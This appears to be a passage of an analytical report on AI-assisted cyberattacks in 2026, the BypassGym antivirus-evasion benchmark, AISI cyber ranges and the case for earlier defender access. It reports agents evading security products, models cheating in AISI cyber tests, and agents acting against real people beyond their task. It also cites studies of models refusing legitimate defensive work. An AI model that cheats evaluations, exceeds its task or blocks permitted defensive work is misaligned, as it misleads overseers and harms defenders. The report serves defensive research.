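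Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), the telecoms company's annual study of data breaches, reports similar findings about attackers' use of AI, but it is not an independent check because its data on this came from Anthropic and cover eleven of the same twelve months. Verizon also counted how many known malware programs already used each technique that attackers had sought AI help with. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5 percent of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none.

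So the attackers mostly wanted new copies of old things, which is better news for behavioural detection than for signatures.

### The NCSC's report of a rise since September 2026

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sees attacks from the victims' side, whichever model the attacker used. On 24 November 2026, three of its officials reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Kris B, Ellen T and Chismon, 2026, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*). Organisations in several sectors had faced attackers using agent frameworks built for red teaming. The attackers ran these frameworks on cheap open models or on model access from illegal resellers, so AI developers' counts would miss many of these attacks.

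According to *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026), such a framework can go from finding a weakness to exploiting it in minutes. It tries every password and entry point it comes across, and uses error messages to correct failed attempts. Some of the attacks caused downtime, and others gave the attacker a foothold in the network.

As with GTG-1002, most of this feedback comes from the systems under attack. But some comes from defences, such as limits on login attempts, and an agent that slows down or switches accounts in response would be adapting to a defence. The NCSC's description doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of feedback.

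The contrast with the 6.5 percent in Anthropic's study is smaller than it looks. Anthropic's sample ends in March 2026, and agents improved a lot between then and the autumn. Anthropic's data can also include attackers who write malware and never use it. Victims can only report attacks that reached their systems, so live activity will always be common among the incidents the NCSC hears about.

The NCSC judged that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new. It said the agents' tools "provide no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attacks exploited old weaknesses, such as default passwords and credentials left in published code. Standard security practice could have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

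Speed still matters when the weaknesses are old. In Verizon's data for 2025, the median time to fully repair a vulnerability that attackers were known to be exploiting was 43 days. An attacker who needs ten minutes per organisation can attack far more of them before they make the repair than one who needs a week, although the extra speed gives little advantage against a single slow organisation.

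The size of the rise is unclear, because it was described only as "marked". Three weeks earlier, at the launch of the NCSC's annual review, officials described a surge in newly found vulnerabilities, but Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, noted that experts had not yet observed a matching rise in exploitation. That is compatible with a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Attackers may have been using AI mostly against old weaknesses rather than new ones. Existing attackers may also have switched to agents, which would raise the number of AI-assisted attacks without raising the total.

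Better recognition may also have played a part, since the frameworks are noisy and the FBI had issued a warning about ARTEX, which the NCSC considers the most prominent. The NCSC warns that later frameworks might be built for stealth, in which case reports could fall while attacks increased.

### Other figures and their denominators

Most other published figures, like Symantec's count of dozens of AI-assisted attacks, don't include the total number of attacks. *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly, Warns CrowdStrike* (Palmer, February 2026) reported the security company's finding that AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled in a year. Without a total, a doubling could be a rise from 1 to 2 percent of all attacks or from 30 to 60 percent.

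CrowdStrike analyst Eric Loui told a conference that by November the company was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly left decisions to AI agents. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) recounts one of his examples, an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina. The attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, without explaining how. Within 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a vulnerability. Attackers like this one clearly let a model make live decisions, but it is hard to tell how typical they are without knowing how many groups don't.

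Verizon has data on more than 22,000 breaches, so it can calculate rates. Its headline figure is that attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability in 31 percent of the breaches where it looked at the route of entry, up from 20 percent the year before. That figure covers vulnerabilities found with or without AI, and many were years old, but CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported it as "AI-detected vulnerabilities" overtaking stolen credentials.

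The most recent figures come from a Reuters survey of 16 security companies, published at the end of November 2026. *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the companies put the increase in breaches at 30 to 100 percent, and that some had turned away victims because they had no staff to spare. The companies blamed AI for making vulnerabilities easier to find. They can tell that they are busier, but a company's caseload can also grow because clients leave an overwhelmed competitor, and a victim whom two companies turn away may be counted more than once. Even if the whole increase is real and AI caused it, easier discovery of vulnerabilities would explain it without any tool adapting to a defence.

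## Experiments that test AI agents against working defences

Incident reports rarely include failed attempts, and readers can't tell from counts of banned accounts whether the attackers' programs worked. In a laboratory, researchers can record every attempt and know which security product it was tested against. The most direct test of this kind is BypassGym, a benchmark that Yuan and colleagues published in November 2026. It covers one step of an attack, which is getting a malicious program to run on a computer with active security software.

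### How BypassGym works

Each run began with a payload, a piece of code that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. The payload cannot start by itself, so an AI agent had to write a program that would carry it onto a Windows computer and run it there. The researchers used five low-cost models: OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and the Chinese models Qwen3.7 Plus, DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 Flash. They tested each model against six security products, using three payloads from publicly available tools, and ran each of the 90 combinations once.

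The agent first submitted its program to a computer without security software, like the control machine in the lab Sophos uncovered. If the program was broken, the agent could repair it up to ten times. A working program then went to a second computer with the security product installed. If the program failed there, the agent received a list of the failed checks and began another round. The run ended at the first success or after ten rounds. The researchers restored the computer to a clean state before every test.

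To count as a success, the program had to start the payload, connect to the attacker's server and keep running for about 80 seconds. The server then had to run a command on the computer and copy a file in each direction. Several earlier studies of AI-written malware relied on scanning services or offline tests and did not check whether the payload ran on a protected computer.

Before testing the agents, Yuan and colleagues ran 18 tests of the three payloads as the public tools produce them, with no added disguise. Only 3 passed. The agents succeeded in 71 of 90 runs (79 percent).

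| Security product | Unmodified payloads that passed | Agent runs that succeeded | Successful programs that still passed weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windows Defender | 0 of 3 | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Trend Micro | 2 of 3 | 14 of 15 | 14 of 14 |
| Kaspersky | 0 of 3 | 13 of 15 | 8 of 13 |
| Elastic | 0 of 3 | 13 of 15 | 10 of 13 |
| Sophos | 0 of 3 | 11 of 15 | 11 of 11 |
| Bitdefender | 1 of 3 | 5 of 15 | 5 of 5 |

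Yuan and colleagues tested only the built-in Windows Defender antivirus, not Microsoft's separate EDR product, so the 15 successes are not evidence about EDR systems like the one that isolated the QNET computer.

One payload got past Bitdefender unmodified, yet only one of the five agents got a program carrying that payload past it. Of the other four, one refused the task and three used up all their rounds. The agents' disguises may have looked more suspicious than the plain version, but with only one unmodified test, the difference could be chance. In some tests, Bitdefender also traced the malicious program back to the researchers' own script that had launched it and deleted both, a more aggressive response than they had planned for.

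DeepSeek succeeded in 17 of 18 runs, the most of any model, and Qwen succeeded in 10, the fewest. GPT-6 Luna succeeded in 14, and refusals partly explain its four failures. One failed run contained 97 refusals, and another ended with a refusal after 25 seconds. GLM refused 35 times in one run but still succeeded. All five are budget models, so restricting only the most capable models would not keep this skill from attackers.

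### Blocking and alerting

If a product flagged a program but didn't stop it, Yuan and colleagues still counted the run as a success. They left alerts out partly because no product makes all its alerts available through a consistent public interface. They also argue that an attacker may not care about an alert as long as commands run and files move.

That is fair for a computer nobody is watching, but in a company with security staff, somebody might read the alert and disconnect the computer. At QNET, Microsoft's system made that decision automatically, 102 seconds after the first alert. BypassGym's 80 seconds of monitoring could easily have ended before then, so an attack that was about to fail would have passed the test.

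The 79 percent is the share of runs in which a product did not stop the program within the first minute or two. The share that would have gone unnoticed could be much lower. The ranking of products could also change, because a product that blocks cautiously but raises good alerts looks worse in this test than it would in a company with people to respond to them.

*Autonomous Adversary* (2026), a study of AI agents in simulated attacks, gives some reason to expect that such agents would trigger alerts. The agents' logs contained repeated actions that standard monitoring products look for, but the study did not measure how often those actions would set off a high-confidence alert.

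### How much feedback from the defence helped

Most of BypassGym's successful runs did not involve adapting to a defence. In 58 of the 71, the program passed its first test against the security product. The agent might have repaired it on the unprotected computer beforehand, but without feedback from the product. In the other 13, the program succeeded only after it had failed against the product and the agent had revised it.

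Of the unmodified payloads, 17 percent passed. The agents succeeded on their first test against the product in 64 percent of runs, and further attempts raised that to 79 percent. They gained much more from building a good program in advance than from reacting to the defence.

Some of the 13 later successes may be due to luck rather than learning, because an agent with ten attempts will sometimes succeed by chance. To measure the effect of feedback, Yuan and colleagues tested GLM and DeepSeek under three conditions, with 18 runs per model in each. When only the first test against the product counted, each model succeeded in 14 runs. Each also succeeded in 14 when it could try repeatedly but was told only whether each attempt had passed or failed. When the feedback included a detailed list of failed checks, GLM succeeded in 15 runs and DeepSeek in 17.

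The first-test figures count only the first test in each detailed-feedback run, so further attempts could only raise the score. The gains of one and three runs could therefore come from repeated attempts as much as from feedback. Comparing pass/fail with detailed feedback is fairer, since the agents had repeated attempts in both.

That comparison has too few runs to show reliably whether the extra detail helps. GLM's scores differ by one run and DeepSeek's by three. If the extra detail made no difference, a gap at least as large as DeepSeek's would still appear about one time in three (by Fisher's exact test). A score of 14 out of 18 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 55 to 91 percent. The scores also changed when the researchers varied how much reasoning the models did. GLM's ranged from 11 to 14 and DeepSeek's from 16 to 17, and DeepSeek scored highest with the least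 reasoning.

Feedback also had little room to help, because each model failed only four of its first tests and so could improve on at most four runs. A test limited to Bitdefender, where most runs failed, would be more informative. An agent quite plausibly does better when it knows which check its program failed, but this experiment is weak evidence for that, and even weaker evidence that a bare pass or fail is useless.

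One DeepSeek run clearly shows a closed loop. The agent's program worked on the unprotected computer but crashed on the one running Sophos. The agent identified two possible causes, consulted reference material supplied by the researchers, changed several parts of the program and passed the second test. The run took 29 minutes. Because the agent made the changes together, the run does not show which one made the difference.

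Other revisions broke programs that had worked. In 17 runs, the agent's program worked on the unprotected computer but failed against the security product, and the agent then produced a new version that failed on the unprotected computer too. In three of its failed runs, Qwen kept resubmitting files it had not changed. These mistakes have no consequences in a lab, but they would be risky on a victim's network.

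Security companies face a dilemma over how much to explain when their products block something. A precise reason helps a customer's staff find the malicious activity, but it helps an attacker who has a copy of the product just as much.

### The effect of expert knowledge

BypassGym gave each agent a guide compiled from public sources, with 37 techniques, three complete reference projects and six templates. The instructions also recommended one general approach, which 50 of the 71 successful programs used. The headline result therefore largely measures how well cheap models can apply and combine known methods.

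Yuan and colleagues measured the guide's effect by removing it. DeepSeek's successes fell from 17 of 18 to 13, and GLM's from 15 to 9. GLM's successful runs also took longer, averaging 66 minutes instead of 31. When the researchers removed only the written explanations and left the code, DeepSeek's successes fell to 15 and GLM's to 13.

This is much stronger evidence than the feedback result. Across the two models, successes fell from 32 of 36 to 22 of 36, and chance alone would produce a difference that large just over 1% of the time.

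Still, GLM succeeded in half its runs without the guide, and DeepSeek in nearly three quarters. Real attackers could also compile their own guide, since the material is public. The results with the guide are probably more relevant for a prepared attacker.

Yuan and colleagues regard their success rates as lower bounds because the guide was deliberately limited. That is reasonable for judging whether an agent can avoid being blocked, but leaving out alerts could easily matter more than limiting the guide when judging whether it can avoid being noticed.

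### How long the programs kept working

The slowest successful run took 2 hours 23 minutes, and one failed run lasted 2 hours 49 minutes. An agent that needs two hours per target would be too slow to adapt during most intrusions. It could still be useful for preparation, depending on how long the finished program keeps working.

Yuan and colleagues tested this by rerunning all 71 successful programs one to four weeks after the original runs. They restored each computer to its clean state, then waited 24 hours so the security product could download updates. Sixty-two programs still passed.

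This makes live adaptation look less important to attackers, because someone whose program will probably still work next month has little reason to rewrite it during a break-in. But the products differed a lot. Kaspersky stopped five of the 13 programs that had got past it, while Trend Micro, Sophos and Bitdefender stopped none.

The replay probably makes the programs look more durable than they would be in use. Each had run only on laboratory computers, whereas malware sent to hundreds of companies gives vendors hundreds of chances to collect a sample. Yuan and colleagues write that most of the programs "remained undetected", but they ignored alerts, so "unblocked" would be more accurate. Of the nine programs that failed, five died or disappeared, and four kept running but never connected to the attacker's server. Some of these failures may have been ordinary malfunctions, not the result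 of an update.

### Attacks on simulated networks

BypassGym ends once the attacker controls one computer. Researchers test what an agent can do next in cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with computers, accounts and weaknesses for the agent to find. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has published results from several of these ranges.

AISI's best-known cyber range is "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 computers. The agent starts with a foothold in the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol completed the range in 7 of 10 attempts, compared with 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 of 10 for Anthropic's Claude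 Mythos Preview.

Open-weight models are further behind. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, finished once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation by UK AISI and the US government's testing centre, CAISI. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. Some open-weight models are very cheap to run, though. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a full-length attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far.

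None of these results involved a working defence. "The Last Ones" has no active defenders or defensive software, and models aren't penalised for actions that would trigger an alert. Its designers also planted a route through the network. An agent has to plan and recover from mistakes to complete that route, so success is good evidence that agents can carry out long attacks, but it can't show whether they adapt to a defence.

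Another AISI range, "Doing Life", has antivirus on every computer and disables some older, less secure protocols. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed it, although it reached step 21 of 23 in three of ten attempts. AISI considered the two ranges similar in overall difficulty, so the added defences may have stopped the model from finishing. But the ranges also involve different attacks, and the steps it never completed could have been hard for some other reason.

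Tests by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for dangerous cyber abilities, also suggest that evasion was a weak point. OpenAI reports that in Irregular's shorter exercises GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 98 percent on attacking simulated networks and 91 percent on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but only 56 percent on evasion, barely above GPT-5.5's 54 percent.

These results date from July 2026, and later models did much better against a harder network. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a range with stronger security and no planted route. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

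The models were told only to gain administrator control of the research section of a fictional company's network. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, quotes AISI's finding that the models "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them" and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 with GPT-6 Astra.

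Zero Energy's computers were running security software, which did not prevent the attack, but there was no security team, or AI system acting as one, to respond. The median run took 15.4 hours, which would have given a real team a long time to notice something. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC advises organisations to reassess their resilience now. The five hours in that title are about a third of the median, so they probably refer to an unusually fast run.

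Other features of the test favoured the models. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. A Windows feature that protects stored passwords was also off, because it worked badly in the simulation. A mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. But AISI thinks larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the models' results.

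Zero Energy is strong evidence that late-2026 models can defeat a well-configured network when nobody responds to the attack, but weaker evidence that they adapt to defences. The models clearly learned from failed experiments, but a completed attack doesn't show whether the security software ever blocked a step and forced them to change their plan.

### Tests with active defenders

Active defenders can make a large difference to whether an attack succeeds. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* describes simulated networks that AI agents attack and defend. The defending agents strengthen systems, watch for intrusions and respond while the attack is under way. Against these defenders, attackers succeeded 0 to 55 percent of the time, depending on the scenario. A smaller model that could run on the defender's own hardware did as well as a leading model in several scenarios, and in one it detected the attacker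 ten times faster.

The attackers' success rate ranged from 0 percent in some set-ups to 55 percent in at least one. An agent's success evidently depends on the network and the defender it faces, so a single overall rate would not mean much.

The consulting firm Booz Allen tested AI models on a defended network. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*, each model had a computer to attack from and no supporting software, and only Claude Mythos gained full control. Booz Allen scored the models using network traffic, security logs and intrusion sensor data, and ignored the models' own reports of their actions.

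Such checks matter because models sometimes cheat. AISI found cheating in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of cyber test runs, depending on the model, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI doesn't take this as proof that the models intended to deceive, but cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. BypassGym has some protection because a run could count as a success only if the attacker's server had exchanged files with the computer.

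In November 2026, GAO reported that there are no widely accepted criteria for evaluating what generative AI can do in either attack or defence. Without them, evaluators could describe GPT-5.6 Sol as a capable network attacker or as one that fails against basic antivirus, depending on the test. It usually completed "The Last Ones", never completed "Doing Life" or Zero Energy, and succeeded at a little over half of Irregular's evasion exercises.

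GAO's policy options include expanding the environments for testing AI. Realistic environments are hard to run safely. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute gave agents internet access during a cyber test because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents used that access to act against real people, well outside their task. AISI reported the incident in August and paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, which make the tests safer but less like a real attack.

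## The argument for giving defenders fuller and earlier access

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardened test network in all 12 of its runs. A company with a similar network would like to run the model against it before an attacker does, and fix whatever it finds. Policy writers use the term "differential access" for deliberately giving defenders better or earlier access to AI than likely attackers. The case for it has five premises:

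1. Attack and defence need overlapping abilities.
2. Blocking those abilities for everyone therefore hinders defenders.
3. Attackers will gain similar abilities later, whatever the developer does.
4. Defenders can use the time before then to repair their systems.
5. Vetting can separate defenders from attackers well enough.

The argument combines two proposals that could be made separately. Fuller access means that the model refuses fewer of defenders' requests, and the case for it depends on the premises about overlap, vetting and the harm from blocking. The case for earlier access depends on those premises and on the two about timing.

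### Overlapping skills and blocked defenders

The overlap between offensive and defensive skills is large but uneven. *Asymmetry by Design*, a 2025 paper on how AI developers could put differential access into practice, pairs five offensive abilities with five defensive ones. Some pairs are nearly the same skill, but another pairs an attacker's ability to stay hidden with a defender's ability to detect intrusions, and a model could be good at one and poor at the other.

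The best measurements of how much blocking hinders defenders come from a student contest. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,390 requests to AI models from the US National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2 percent of them. The refusal rate was 43.8 percent for requests about hardening systems, 34.3 percent for those about analysing malware and zero for those about reading logs. The models refused 30.5 percent of requests containing words like "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of the rest.

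The models refused 21.8 percent of requests from students who said they were authorised, against 11.6 percent of the others. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models have learned to treat such claims as tricks. That suspicion is reasonable, since GTG-1002's operators used a false claim of this kind to get Claude's help. So developers need to check who a user is outside the conversation, where lying is harder. The study's most dramatic figure, a 50 percent refusal rate for requests with both attack vocabulary and a claim of authorisation, deserves little weight because the published percentages imply that only about ten requests had both.

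The three models in the study date from 2024, and its count of refusals includes vague answers and advice to consult a professional. But the problem has continued with later models. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team wanted AI to help reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Ondrejka (2026) recounts in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* that the safety controls on commercial models blocked the work because the log was full of attack commands. The team switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), and finished in hours rather than days. Ondrejka's company sells AI software to the military and has a declared commercial interest in the access rules.

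The incident supports the second premise, but it also suggests a limit on the harm, because Hugging Face had a good enough substitute. Blocked defenders lose the difference in capability between the best model and the best one that will answer them, plus the time they spend switching. That difference may be small for reading a log and much larger for finding subtle flaws in an operating system.

### How long attackers take to catch up

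Early access gives defenders a head start only if attackers do not already have the same ability. If attackers were never going to get it, developers would have no deadline for deciding whom to trust.

UK AISI estimates that leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. It calls the gap a "preparation time" for defenders. The four-month figure comes from short exercises and the seven-month figure from long simulated attacks, where AISI has fewer tests and less confidence. AISI warns that the estimate can't be used to predict when open models will match the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Kimi K3, which AISI and CAISI tested in July, was still well behind.

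When open models catch up, they may come with few restrictions. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cyber tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it. Some attackers will get the same capabilities earlier by stealing accounts or model files.

Few people in this debate dispute that AI's cyber abilities will spread. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), the company's plan for wider defensive access, says that cyber-capable AI "almost certainly will" become available worldwide. Critics of restriction say the same, so the disagreement is about what to do in the meantime.

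### What a head start is worth

Suppose a new model finds 1,000 flaws in a set of systems on its first day, and defenders repair half of the remaining flaws every 60 days. The number left after t days is 1,000 × 0.5^(t/60). A 120-day lead over attackers leaves 250 flaws unrepaired, and a 30-day lead leaves about 707. These numbers are invented, but the calculation shows that the benefit of early access depends on the length of the lead and the speed of repair.

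| Assumption | Flaws left after a 30-day lead | Flaws left after a 120-day lead |
|---|---|---|
| Stock halves every 60 days | 71% | 25% |
| Same, but repairs start 45 days late | 100% | 42% |
| Stock halves every 180 days | 89% | 63% |
| Stock halves every 60 days, and 5 new flaws appear each day | 83% | 57% |
| Stock halves every 180 days, and 5 new flaws appear each day | 103% | 111% |

A delay for approval and set-up can use up a short lead. If new flaws keep arriving, no lead, however long, can bring the number of unrepaired flaws below a certain level. With five new flaws a day and the faster repair rate, that level is about 433, where defenders repair flaws as fast as new ones arrive. If repairs are slow and new flaws keep arriving, defenders end the lead with more flaws than they started with.

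The share of flaws left also differs from the share of risk left. If a network has ten flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in, and each independently has a 25 percent chance of remaining, at least one will remain 94 percent of the time. But if an attacker needs three particular flaws in sequence, all three will remain less than 2 percent of the time. The same 120 days therefore reduces risk far more for an organisation with several layers of defence.

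*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models the argument more formally as a game in which an AI developer decides how long to keep a new model from attackers. Defenders must find a flaw, write a repair, test it, release it and wait for users to install it, while attackers only have to find the flaw and write an exploit. When both sides get each new model at the same time, the frequency of attacks in the game rises from 0.27 with GPT-4o to 0.34 with Mythos Preview, and defenders end up hardly better off. When defenders have Mythos Preview and attackers are one model behind, the frequency falls to 0.26.

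Landolt and colleagues calculated that the best lead for defenders with Mythos Preview was 168 days with two flaws and 84 days with one. Neither number should be used for planning, because they chose the penalty for delay themselves and estimated the models' success rates by having GPT-5.1 play five security experts. Their general result, that defenders gain more from being ahead than from both sides improving together, is more believable because it follows from the longer list of steps.

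Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, asks how likely defenders are to finish in time. Let μ be the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ the rate at which attackers obtain a substitute, and τ the length of the lead. If both waiting times are random with constant rates, the chance that defenders finish before attackers get a substitute and before the lead ends is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

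In one of Commey's examples, defenders take two years on average to make repairs, attackers take three months to get a substitute model, and the defenders' lead lasts a year. Defenders finish first about 11 percent of the time, and even an unlimited lead would barely help, because attackers usually get their substitute first. The chance is much higher with more favourable numbers. Landolt and colleagues use 63 days as the average repair time in the software sector. If attackers take five and a half months on average to get a substitute, the middle of AISI's range, defenders with a one-year lead have about a 73 percent chance of finishing first. That is probably optimistic, since it allows no time for defenders to get access or learn to use the model.

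Some evidence from practice supports this argument. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) found that these organisations disclosed many more flaws without taking longer to fix them, though Mosk could not observe whether customers installed the fixes.

Software flaws are also only part of what defenders need to fix. *Asymmetry by Design* examined five attacks or campaigns against infrastructure and concluded that misconfiguration was the main problem in every one. The attackers who shut down the Colonial Pipeline in 2021, for example, got in through a remote-access system that did not require a second form of identification. A software company can't patch that, so someone at the pipeline company has to notice the setting and change it, which requires staff more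 than an advanced model.

### Whether vetting works well enough

Vetting does not have to be perfect. Ondrejka wants wider access for defenders even while conceding that an intruder can steal a verified user's credentials and that an insider can misuse a model.

Suppose 10,000 people apply, 1 percent of them are attackers, and vetting stops 95 percent of those attackers, so five get in. If the model is only slightly better than one they could download, the benefit to thousands of defenders outweighs the added harm, but if it can carry out a whole intrusion unaided, five may be too many. Whether the last premise holds therefore depends on the model, how many people apply and how quickly the developer notices misuse.

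### *Asymmetry by Design* and its three approaches

*Asymmetry by Design* uses the same reasoning to propose narrowing access as models become more dangerous. It describes three approaches along a scale, with sample schemes for each.

| Approach | When it applies | Who gets access | Sample schemes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promote access | Lower-risk abilities | As many defenders as possible, sometimes everyone | Early access and public support for companies that build security tools for critical infrastructure |
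| Manage access | Medium-risk abilities | Vetted users, in tiers | Exploit writing for authorised independent researchers; a coalition of major software and security companies that finds flaws before release |
| Deny by default | Highest-risk abilities | Very few | The model's owner tests other organisations' defences with simulated state-level attacks, without handing over the model |

A developer first rates the model's cyber abilities from 0 to 6, on a scale based on AISI's, where level 4 represents a human expert and level 6 a well-resourced state. The highest rating in any area guides how tightly the developer restricts access. This is cautious but imprecise, because malware analysts would struggle to get a model that is excellent at writing exploits but ordinary at analysing malware, unless the developer can block exploit writing separately.

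The developer then matches models' abilities to defenders' jobs. A model that finds unknown flaws is more useful to the company that writes the software than to a power company's incident team, which would gain more from a model that investigates alerts.

The paper sorts defenders by how much depends on them and how well they could use the model safely. "Keystone defenders", such as Microsoft, Apple and CrowdStrike, score high on both. Much also depends on "low-maturity critical actors", including many energy and water companies, but they lack staff and run old equipment. "Force multipliers" are mostly independent researchers and academics, who are skilled but numerous and hard to supervise.

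Water companies badly need help but can do little with direct access to an advanced model, so the paper proposes giving access to the vendors and service providers that protect them. It is less confident that keystone defenders need special treatment, because they have the money and motive to adopt AI without it. It also acknowledges that developers need much better analysis of specific threats before they can justify how strictly they limit access.

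### A small group, everyone verified, or everyone

Anthropic's early release of Mythos Preview is the clearest example of starting with a small group. Mosk counts 12 launch partners, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that Anthropic did not name. The main argument for this approach is that a small group can protect many others. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, it can protect a billion computers whose owners never use the model. A few dozen organisations are also much easier to vet and watch than thousands of people.

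The obvious disadvantage is to everyone outside the programme. Independent researchers had no access, and Anthropic's terms excluded Chinese and Russian companies, whose products people elsewhere also use. But Mosk found that researchers who had worked only on the Glasswing companies' software reported 57 percent fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' products. They moved to software the model had not been used on, so some of the benefit spread to companies without access.

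OpenAI has argued that anyone it can verify should have access. When it announced in April 2026 that it would admit thousands of individual defenders, its researcher Fouad Matin said that no one should be "picking winners and losers", Axios reported in *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), which does not come from a model vendor, reaches a similar position. It argues that verified access is the most promising middle course, because closed access makes the benefit narrow and dependent on one company's private choices, while general release makes attacks cheaper to attempt. Thousands of defenders know obscure systems that no small group would examine, but each extra thousand users gives vetting more chances to fail.

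In August 2026, OpenAI organised an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. It says there is a "defenders' window" in which to strengthen systems before AI-enabled attacks become far more widespread "in the coming months". According to Otto (2026), in *100-plus companies call for ‘global surge’ in AI-powered cyber defense*, more than 100 organisations signed at first, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. TechInformed later counted more than 150, including Hugging Face.

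The letter's signatories ask governments to speed up trusted access programmes and get defensive AI to hospitals, water companies and local governments. They ask AI developers for money, training and hands-on help as well as access. Many signatories sell AI or security products, so they stand to gain from the surge in spending they recommend. They may still be right, but the letter's details suggest a more modest role for restricted models than its tone does. The weaknesses it lists include excessive permissions, weak passwords and other login controls, and unpatched software. An organisation can start fixing most of these today without anyone's approval. The signatories also advise using cheaper models for most of the work and saving the most advanced ones for the hardest problems.

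The most prominent protest against restriction came two months earlier, after the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers (Hendrix, 2026, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban*). Nearly 150 security leaders signed the *Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections*, organised by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief. The letter argues that Chinese open-weight models are only months behind and that taking the best tools from defenders in the meantime is dangerous.

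The letter also says Anthropic's models are "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that losing them is dangerous. The signatories have a partial answer, because the finding that prompted the order was that Fable 5 could spot insecure code, which they say other models can also do. Mythos Preview was a bigger advance. Mosk reports that it scored 57.2 on a US government test of exploit writing, compared with 40.7 for GPT-5.5.

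Lifting the order, as the signatories asked, would have restored a tiered system in which Fable 5 was public with strong safeguards and Mythos 5 went only to vetted organisations. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos said that only the Mythos models could turn such findings into fully autonomous attacks.

The case for open release goes further, because a defender who has downloaded a model can use it on confidential data, adapt it, and keep it if a company or government later withdraws access. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) warns that access to hosted models can be revoked and that the advantage goes to those who can "access, afford and operate" the best ones. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*, Mythos 5 became available again to a limited group on 30 June, 18 days after the order. That delay would have taken up more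 than half of a 30-day head start.

Commey's model gives open release more support than might be expected. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, releasing an AI model openly with safeguards was best in 43.6 percent, a head start followed by open release in 31.3 percent, permanent restriction in 18.3 percent, and open release with minimal safeguards in 6.8 percent. These percentages are not probabilities, and wider ranges for the assumptions bring permanent restriction almost level with safeguarded release. The dispute is hard to settle because, in the model, restriction does best when casual misuse is severe and capable attackers are slow to find substitutes, and nobody has measured either well.

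For a model as far ahead as Mythos Preview was in April 2026, the best choice seems to be to start with a small group and then widen access. If that is too cautious, some defenders get access a few months late, whereas no one can take back a model's weights once they are released. The case for keeping the group small weakens as substitutes appear, and a developer that never widens access will end up protecting very little.

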